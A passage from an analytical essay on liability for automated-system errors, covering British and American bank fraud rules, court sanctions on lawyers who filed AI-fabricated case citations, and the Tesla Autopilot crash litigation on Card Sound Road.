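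Congress had passed a law on such disputes two years earlier. The section of the U.S. Code on *Consumer liability* requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed electronic withdrawal. If it can't, the customer normally loses $50 at most. The limit rises to $500 for customers who take more than two business days to report a lost card, and those who don't report a false entry on a statement within 60 days can lose more. Customers therefore bear some of the risk, but mainly for failing to report a problem promptly, which they can control.

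British courts and regulators asked less of the banks. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who advised in several of the resulting court cases, reports that British banks told complaining customers that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of friends or relatives. His *Liability and Computer Security* describes a policeman who came home from holiday to find that six withdrawals had taken £460 from his account. When he complained, the bank accused him of attempted deception and he stood trial. It emerged at the trial that the bank had investigated none of its 150 to 200 other disputed transactions.

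Customers could look after their cards and PINs but could not see the rest of the system, while banks could read the logs, fix the software, supervise their staff and put cameras on the machines. British banks had little reason to do so while customers bore the losses. Anderson reports that they kept no central record of complaints, so they could not spot patterns of fraud, and that dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught. He estimates that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect employees to steal them about twice every working day. The thieves tended to withdraw money near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless.

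The banks' estimates of their own error rate were unreliable. In 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most 1 in 1.5 million withdrawals. Pressure from a lawsuit by hundreds of customers raised the official figure in stages to 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000.

*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, summarises the result with the often-repeated claim that British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. The evidence for both parts is weaker than the claim suggests.

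The claim about spending seems to rest on a comparison of equipment. Anderson found that British banks handled PINs in hardware security modules, essentially computers in a safe, while most American banks used ordinary software. British bankers wanted to be able to point to the modules when fighting customers' claims. American bankers would gain only if the modules reduced fraud, and generally saw no point in buying them. If this explanation is right, a hospital that can escape liability by showing that it took care may also buy whatever looks good in court.

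Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* cites Anderson's 1993 paper for the claim that British banks lost more to fraud per person than American banks, but Anderson's paper doesn't compare losses in the two countries. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature while working for the customers who were suing the banks. His findings are good evidence of how frauds happened in Britain, but they can't show how much fraud the American rule would have prevented there.

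British bankers had warned that refunding everyone who complained would bring a great many false claims. In the United States, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. That figure doesn't include losses from customers becoming more careless with their cards, which may also have happened but which nobody seems to have measured. Anderson notes in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* that British banks later limited customers' liability for disputed cash-machine withdrawals to £50.

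The banks correspond to the hospital, because they bought their security equipment from vendors such as IBM. The American rule moved losses from customers to buyers, so it supports protecting affected persons but is not evidence for holding buyers liable instead of vendors. Having money to protect also does not, by itself, enable a buyer to check a vendor's claims. Anderson found that very few banks could tell good security products from mediocre ones, and that vendors were more likely to flatter a buyer than to admit that the buyer needed expert help. One vendor supplied alarms for bank vaults in over a dozen countries and claimed for years that their signals were encrypted. When Anderson helped to test the system, the scrambling was too weak to stop even an amateur.

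### The American chip-card rule of 2015

A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data almost useless. But chips help little unless customers have chip cards and shops have chip terminals, so banks and shops could each wait for the other to pay for the change.

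American card networks such as Visa broke this deadlock by changing who paid for fraud. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. From then on, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both had adopted chips or if neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to adopt chip terminals.

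Chip cards and terminals spread quickly. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that purchases using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from less than 5% of in-person card payments, excluding prepaid cards, in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. According to Visa (2019), the number of places accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 to 3.7 million in under four years.

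The effect on fraud is much less clear. Visa also reported that, by March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% across all shops. Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, got different results using Federal Reserve data on debit cards. The table combines those results with Hayashi's 2026 update, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, and shows counterfeit fraud in cents per $100 of in-person spending.

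| Debit card network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa, Mastercard and similar | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Networks that grew out of cash machines | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Both sets of figures may be right, since Visa's stop in early 2019 and Hayashi's run to 2023 but leave out credit cards. But Visa had promoted the technology, and Hayashi's longer series shows that the early improvement on the larger card networks' debit cards did not last.

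One reason may be that the cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals can copy a stripe onto a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal then reads the stripe instead. Many other countries also required a PIN with the chip, whereas Visa, Mastercard and similar US networks accepted a signature, and in 2018 they stopped requiring even a signature. Debit fraud with lost or stolen cards on those networks tripled from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023. All in-person fraud on those networks cost 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 1.0 cent in Australia.

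A shop could tell whether it had a chip terminal and could buy one, and most did, but it could not take the stripe off the cards or make the networks require a PIN. Shops on the Visa-type networks still bore more of the losses than the issuing banks in 2021, at 7.9 cents per $100 compared with 4.3 cents. Nobody knows how much counterfeit fraud there would have been without chips, so the liability rule may have prevented a good deal. The data establish only that it got terminals installed. A rule that made hospitals liable unless they held a certificate for each AI tool could likewise produce many certificates without making patients much safer.

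Some criminals may have moved online, where a chip does not help. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, found that online and other remote fraud rose gradually, without the immediate surge that many other countries had. Debit card fraud of all kinds cost 17.6 cents per $100 in 2023, up from 7.8 cents in 2011, according to *Fed report* (2025), a summary of official data by ICBA, a bankers' association.

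Customers' legal protection did not change, so this case cannot show whether protection makes them careless. The fraud losses they bore themselves still rose on the Visa-type networks, from 2.5 cents per $100 in 2021 to 3.3 cents in 2023. Hayashi suggests that customers may have become slower to report fraud or banks stricter about refunds, but the data can't separate the two.

### British refunds for customers tricked into paying

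A bank that must refund unauthorised payments may still owe nothing when a criminal persuades the customer to make the payment. Moore sent $789.99 to a scammer through PayPal, which closed the complaint within 18 minutes because Moore had authorised the payment. Moore argues that criminals have turned to such scams because banks and platforms don't pay for them and therefore do less to stop them. In 2023, victims reported to the FBI that they lost $628 million to types of crime for which these companies usually pay, and $11.5 billion to types for which they usually don't.

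The difference fits Moore's argument but is weak evidence for it. A customer who has already received a refund has less reason to report a loss to the FBI. The crimes are also very different, since a fake investment can take someone's life savings, while a stolen card usually has a spending limit.

Britain has since changed the rule for these scams, known there as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Consumers lost £460 million to them in 2023. Some banks had followed a voluntary refund code, but since October 2024 payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who did not take enough care. The rule does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and generally excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts.

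The split matches what each firm can see. The sending firm knows the customer's habits and can warn the customer or delay an unusual payment. The receiving firm knows who opened the account and can notice large sums from strangers passing through it, while the customer has only the scammer's story to go on. Before the rule, receiving firms had much less reason to look for such payments.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule for most bank transfers, commissioned a review of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month. Payment firms told the evaluators that the rule was an important reason for strengthening their controls, and fraud fell most at the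 firms that previously had the highest rates.

The rule covered every firm, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and could not control for other causes. The larger falls at the worst firms suggest that the rule had an effect, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often move back towards the average in the next. Some fraud may also have shifted to payments outside the rule. Victims of investment scams can take a long time to realise they have been defrauded, so the evaluation could not show whether long-running scams became less common.

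Frontier Economics put the extra cost of prevention and administration at £44 million to £56 million a year and concluded that the benefits were larger. This calculation assumes that the rule caused the whole £73 million fall. If it caused less than 60% of the fall, even the lowest cost estimate would exceed the saving. Frontier Economics argues that fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because scammers now use AI. If so, the true saving would be larger.

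More recent figures do not show whether the improvement has lasted. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest so far, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). But that total counts claims by when firms closed them, and some of the scams will have happened much earlier.

Firms refunded victims 65% of the value of all APP losses after the rule, up from 54% before. The PSR (2026) reports a higher figure, 88%, because it counts only claims that the rule covers.

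There is little sign that refunds made customers careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customer behaviour affected reported fraud, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, and the rest are unlikely to have taken more risks because of it. If more people learn about the policy, customers could become less careful.

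Frontier Economics also evaluated a policy that involved no liability. Since October 2023 the PSR has published how much APP fraud the largest banking groups have and how much they refund. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier found little evidence that publication itself led them to prevent more fraud or led customers to choose a different bank. This suggests that publishing AI vendors' error rates may change little unless buyers also lose money when they choose badly.

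### Two differences from AI products

A fraudulent withdrawal has an exact value and appears on a statement, and a refund repairs most of the damage. A missed tumour, by contrast, may stay hidden for years. Even after someone finds it, doctors may disagree about whether earlier treatment would have helped, and no payment can restore the patient's health.

Fraud also happens often enough for firms to learn from it. Britain has about 35,000 scam payments a month, so a large bank that introduces a new warning can soon see whether it works. A hospital that produces 50,000 patient summaries a year would see a one-in-100,000 error only about once every two years, and its staff might not recognise it.

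## Lawyers punished for citations that AI invented

Courts have held users responsible for AI errors for longer in legal practice than in any other field. Since 2023, judges have penalised lawyers for filing briefs that cite decisions a chatbot made up. If punishing users works in any field, it should work in law, because lawyers are trained professionals who can usually pay a penalty, their opponents have a reason to look for mistakes, and anyone can check within minutes whether a case exists.

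### Why the lawyer who signs is responsible

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a reply using ChatGPT, which made up court decisions. Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the reply and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

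Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find seven of the decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up citations and had searched for one of the cases without finding it. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could invent a case. When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted fake excerpts, and they did not begin to admit the truth until late May. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, as LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reported.

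Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. The lawyers were at fault for filing the results unchecked and then standing by them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal basis. The firm normally shares the responsibility, so an organisation that could set rules for AI use is held responsible along with the individual. Other courts have reasoned the same way. Judges on Oregon's appeals court, quoted by Law & Crime, held that the signer certifies the citations whether a colleague or a computer drafted them.

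Under this approach, the court doesn't have to work out which tool invented a case or why. It imposes a duty of reasonable care rather than strict liability, but the difference hardly matters for invented cases, because a lawyer who looks up every citation will find the fakes.

### From $5,000 to $110,000

The largest American penalty so far came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette sued her brothers for $12 million, and her side filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the brothers' lawyers pointed out the fakes, her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, deleted them and refiled the arguments. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and dismissed the claims for good, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

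In two orders, from December 2025 and March 2026, Clarke also made Couvrette's lawyers pay $110,204.38. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from a company that sells legal data, breaks down the total. Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, rates the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had set a few days earlier in another case. The remaining $94,704.38 was for the brothers' legal fees. Brigandi owed 85% of that, and Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer who had sponsored Brigandi's appearance in Oregon, owed 15%. Murphy hadn't written or signed the briefs, but Clarke held that leaving everything to Brigandi broke a court rule requiring local lawyers to participate meaningfully.

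Clarke explained why the fine alone was not enough: "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." A lawyer who knows that citing a fake case costs $500 might decide that the time a chatbot saves is worth the risk.

Vaquill AI's comparison with earlier orders shows how the largest awards grew.

| Case | Date | Amount | Who had to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mata v. Avianca | June 2023 | $5,000 | Two lawyers and their firm |
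| Wadsworth v. Walmart | February 2025 | $5,000 | Three lawyers |
| Lacey v. State Farm | May 2025 | $31,100 | Two law firms |
| ByoPlanet v. Johansson | July 2025 | $85,568 | One lawyer |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 | Two lawyers |

Most of the growth comes from making lawyers pay for the time others spent dealing with fake citations. Opponents' legal fees make up 86% of the Couvrette total. Opponents also have a reason to check citations, since they can recover the cost of exposing a fake.

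Ordinary penalties have risen much less. A New York judge wrote in April 2025 that they tended to be between $1,500 and $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a Maine judge required only a training course and new office procedures in May 2026. Lawyers who quickly admit the error may avoid a penalty altogether. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon firm that satisfied the court by promptly admitting to two fake citations and taking corrective steps.

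Court-ordered penalties may also go unpaid. By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. In July Brigandi asked the court to drop the sanctions and said that he had never used AI, and the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case.

Brigandi may be right that he didn't use AI. Clarke cited unrebutted evidence that Couvrette had probably used it to draft the briefs herself. Under Rule 11, Clarke could not fine her for the faulty legal arguments because she had a lawyer, but she lost her $12 million claim.

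### People who escape the penalties

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide about material that AI fabricated. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

People without lawyers have no licence to lose and often little money. New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). People without lawyers also find it harder to check citations, because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026). Going easy on them seems fair, but it means that the sums in the table can have had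 little effect on most of the people filing fake citations.

People who represent themselves still risk losing the case, which may matter more to them than a fine. That risk deters only those who know that the citations could be false.

Some judges now expect opposing lawyers to catch these errors. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes two examples. In one California case, a court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabrications but refused to award fees to the other side, which had not noticed them. In another, a man lost the right to complain about two fake cases because his own lawyer had copied them into a proposed order. This expectation makes some economic sense, because opponents have to read the cited cases anyway to answer the argument. But it also shifts part of the burden onto people who never used the AI.

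### The count rises for three years, then falls

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the database that Hicks cites. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

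The level is still high. The first three quarters of 2026 produced 1,273 cases, compared with 944 in all earlier years together.

Liu and colleagues, however, had reported in June that the number of filings with fabricated citations was growing every year despite sanctions. They had identified over 1,000 such filings, partly from Charlotin's data. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because annual totals that stop before the middle of 2026 would not show a fall that began that spring.

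### Why the count may have fallen

Late reporting could explain some of the fall. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and searches, so some enter the database months after the decision. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Law reported 712 decisions in the database. It now lists 944 from the years before 2026, about a third more. If late additions raised the third-quarter figure for 2026 by 23%, it would match the first quarter's.

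That much growth now looks unlikely. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used the same database in October, when it listed 939 matters from before 2026. By late November it listed only five more, so the database is gaining few old cases. The fall between the first and third quarters is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than it looks. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and its cases have had the least time to reach the database.

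Better tools are a plausible cause, but the best experiment on this ended too early to confirm it. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

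If errors are independent, those rates give a document with ten citations a 94%, 12% and 49% chance of containing at least one fake. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, so there is more to check and each check is harder. Demir, writing in October 2026, also says that hallucination rates did not fall steadily across ChatGPT versions, but he is citing Liu's experiment, so this is not independent evidence. Neither paper measures how often the models of 2026 invent citations in a legal draft, so Charlotin could be right about what happened next.

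Sanctions fit the timing of the fall less well. *Mata* was already famous in 2023, and cases multiplied for more than two years afterwards. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, observes that the problem persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Judges quoted by Liu and colleagues concluded that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." The biggest awards came only in the second half of 2025 and early 2026, shortly before the count fell, so they may have contributed.

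Growing use of AI also makes sanctions look less effective than they were. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% the year before. If many more people use AI, the total number of fake citations can rise even as each user becomes more careful.

The quarterly totals combine lawyers and other filers. Counting them separately would help to tell these explanations apart, because a fall caused by large penalties should be concentrated among lawyers, while one caused by better free chatbots should appear in both groups.

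### Errors that a lookup does not catch

The fall may also reflect a change in the kind of mistake. A free search immediately shows that a case does not exist, but not whether a real case supports the point in the brief. In Demir's October count, 933 of 2,203 matters involved real authorities cited for points they did not support. Experienced lawyers can make such errors too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a federal prosecutor's filing contained invented quotations and misstated what real cases had decided.

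AI is not yet good at finding these errors. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered genuine citations and asked 14 configurations of AI models to spot the changes. When Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one, the models noticed 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they noticed 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They tended to accept any page that discussed the right topic.

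Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-5 system that could search legal databases. It found 84% of the errors they had planted, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer using it would have to check every warning.

Demir's own experiment tested models from 2026. He gave them passages from court opinions and asked them to choose from a list what a cited case had decided. In some lists he replaced the correct answer with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those lists. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best models may do better. But the test shows how an AI tool that doesn't invent cases can still attach the wrong case to an argument.

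If more errors are now of this kind, opponents and judges will miss more of them, and the count of detected errors will fall faster than the number of bad briefs. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### Whether the penalties reached the vendors

Supporters of holding users responsible expect lawyers who fear sanctions to demand reliable tools, and vendors that exaggerate to lose business. Some vendors of legal research software once marketed their tools as free of hallucinations. In a Stanford evaluation first released in 2024, which Demir cites, such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That rate was lower than for general-purpose chatbots but far above the zero that some vendors had advertised.

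Those figures are now out of date. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls people who still use them against vendors "foolish and cringe", because the evaluation left out newer models even at the time and tools have become much better since. The newer tests by Verma and Demir examine AI models rather than the research products that law firms buy, so they don't provide current figures for those products.

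Vendors have at least changed what they offer in response to the sanctions. Litmas AI, which sells software to lawyers, lists the professional consequences of fake citations on its website and promises to "eliminate the risk" of false case law by checking every citation against real case databases. This claim is more specific than "hallucination-free". A database check can catch most citations to cases that don't exist, but it is much less effective at catching real cases that don't support the argument.

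This is some evidence that users' liability creates demand for safer tools. However, the argument depends most on law firms refusing to buy tools without independently measured error rates and on vendors competing by publishing those rates, and there is little sign of either. Firms that fear sanctions can be persuaded by a vendor's assurances as easily as by test results.

Penalties for lawyers can also put little pressure on the makers of general-purpose chatbots. Lawyers are a small part of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI would lose little if all of them became more careful. It has other reasons to reduce hallucinations, since they affect every kind of customer. So if better models led to fewer cases of invented citations, that would not show that punishing lawyers had improved the models.

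None of the penalties described here fell on a vendor. Rule 11 lets a court punish lawyers, law firms and the parties to a case, but not the company whose software wrote the brief. A punished lawyer could try suing the vendor, but would have to explain why a professional with a duty to check had not done so, and recovering a $5,000 penalty would not cover the cost of the lawsuit. The vendor can therefore expect to keep its subscription fee. This fits the supervision model's prediction that vendors have little reason to invest in accuracy that users cannot see if only users are liable.

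### The State Farm filings

A 2026 case shows that a lawyer can file false citations even after choosing a tool designed for legal work. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga was suing the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles over a house fire. In August, her lawyers told the court that they could not find some of the cases cited in State Farm's filings. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, confirmed that seven citations across eight filings did not exist and that others had wrong titles or false quotations.

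Robinson had used Irys, an AI product for lawyers. LAist reported that she wrote that she had wrongly believed Irys was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a long-established legal database, and checked citations itself.

In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa compared Robinson's belief with the vendor's published material. By late August, Irys was advertising itself as an alternative to Westlaw that needs no Westlaw subscription. Its documentation described citation checking as a separate function from case search. Brinsa cautions that this material does not establish which features Robinson had or what she saw on her screen.

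If the documentation was the same when she used the product, the vendor had not made a false claim about Westlaw. Robinson could have learned what the tool did by reading about it or asking, and her firm could have told its lawyers which products checked citations. That supports holding the firm responsible. But a better design might prevent such errors more cheaply across all of the vendor's customers, for instance by checking citations automatically or marking every unchecked one.

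Others have made Robinson's mistake. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which a supervising lawyer believed that the firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI. Lawyers still need to check the output even when a tool really is connected to Westlaw. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote some filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

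### Why cheap checks did not happen

Looking up ten citations might take a lawyer 15 minutes, which costs $100 at $400 an hour. Suppose a model with GPT-5.1's error rate writes the draft, giving it a 49% chance of containing a fake citation. Suppose courts catch one in ten drafts with fakes and impose a $5,000 penalty each time. The expected penalty for not checking is then $245, more than twice the cost of the check. By the Learned Hand formula, skipping the check is negligent even before counting the time that fakes waste for opponents and judges. Doctors often have no such quick check, so the courts are a favourable test of user liability.

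A lawyer who understood these odds would check citations, even at the penalties of 2023. But Schwartz didn't think that ChatGPT could invent a case, and Robinson thought that her software had already done the checking. A fine won't deter someone who thinks there is no risk, whether it is $5,000 or $110,000. The hospital that believed a false accuracy claim took no precautions for the same reason, though these lawyers mostly misled themselves. Larger penalties can still help by making the news, because a lawyer who reads about Couvrette learns that the risk exists.

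Other lawyers know the risk but don't check the citations. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. It also reports a study that found service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Law firms can change that by assigning someone to check each brief before filing, which is a reason to keep firms liable alongside the lawyer who signs.

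Errors are harder to catch when the cited cases are real but don't support the brief. A lawyer has to read the cases to find out, which costs $2,000 for ten cases at half an hour each. If these errors were as common as invented cases and courts caught them as often, the average penalty would have to be about $41,000 for the threat of it alone to justify the reading. Good lawyers have other reasons to read the cases they cite, such as wanting to win. But as AI tools stop inventing cases and start misusing real ones, courts will find it harder to make users check by punishing them.

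## Driver-assistance systems: the driver, the maker and the name on the product

A driver supervising a car that steers itself may have only seconds to notice a mistake and cannot know when it will come, whereas a lawyer can check a citation at any time before filing a brief. Carmakers have still sold these systems on terms much like those for legal research software, in which the product does most of the work and the user answers for the result.

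### Assistance and automation

The standards body SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere without help). For liability, the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct the system, so it counts only as driver assistance. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system drives under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may then look away but must take over when the system alerts them.

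Tesla's Autopilot and the more capable system it sells in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, are both Level 2 systems. Tesla's manual tells drivers to hold the wheel and stay fully attentive, and the car displays a similar message each time they turn on automatic steering.

When people sued over Autopilot crashes, Tesla blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defense sometimes worked. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Most other suits ended without a trial.

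### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a task often leaves people with the part they do worst, which is watching for rare failures. Experiments in the 1940s had found that people watching for rare signals begin to miss them within about half an hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed far more failures of an automated system when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

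If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 40 miles a day has to catch one mistake every 250 days of driving. If the system improves to one mistake every 100,000 miles, the next mistake is almost seven years away, and the driver will probably have stopped watching long before then. Drivers therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, whereas the economic model held that share fixed.

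In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The car's test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

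Vasquez was inattentive, but she had not chosen the car or its settings, or decided that one person should monitor it alone. Her case is close to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human is blamed. A Tesla owner's position is different because the owner is both the buyer and the operator.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping its driver-assistance package would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend,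 Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Judge Beth Bloom separated the agreed facts from the disputed ones in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking. If he had been, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He accepted that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

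The evidence against Tesla showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla also had a record of how he drove. He had 23 "strikeouts" in three months, meaning Autopilot had locked him out for repeatedly ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

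The plaintiffs' experts criticised three design choices. The manual limited automatic steering to highways and similar roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road. The car measured attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, without using a camera to track where he was looking. The emergency braking was not designed to respond to a vehicle parked off the road.

The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, predicted that human intervention would very soon make driving less safe.

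It is hard to show that any of this influenced McGee. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he didn't think Musk's statements had affected his purchase. He said, though, that he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one of people driving Teslas without using their hands. One of the plaintiffs' experts admitted having no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

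The evidence about drivers in general is somewhat better. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot. No more than about a third thought so for any of the names other carmakers used. Neither survey measured how people drive, but the second suggests that a system's name affects what drivers expect of it.

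Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car. WSHB, a law firm that analysed the case from the defence side, explains that the marketing still mattered at trial as a reason for punitive damages, which are added to the victims' compensation to punish the defendant.

### Seconds before the crash and months before it

Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Looking up would have taken no effort. Over the previous three months, however, Tesla was better placed, because it had recorded his misuse and could have changed the software in every car it had sold, for instance by locking out repeat offenders for longer or blocking automatic steering on unsuitable roads. Who the least-cost avoider is therefore depends on which precaution a court considers.

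The manufacturer of a connected car can also see how carefully people use it, contrary to Hay and Spier's assumption about manufacturers. Tesla had 23 records of McGee's carelessness, which the people standing by the road had no way of knowing about.

Tesla could also have known about the remedies. After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla was one of six companies that were sent the recommendations, and it did not respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, later found that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive and called the name misleading. Tesla responded with a recall but still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. One of the plaintiffs' experts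 thought the recall's changes would "probably" have prevented McGee's crash by suspending him from Autopilot that day.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues that McGee alone was to blame. Tesla said that he was pressing the accelerator, that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances, and that he would have avoided the crash by paying attention. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that makers might abandon such features if they had to pay for the harm those drivers cause.

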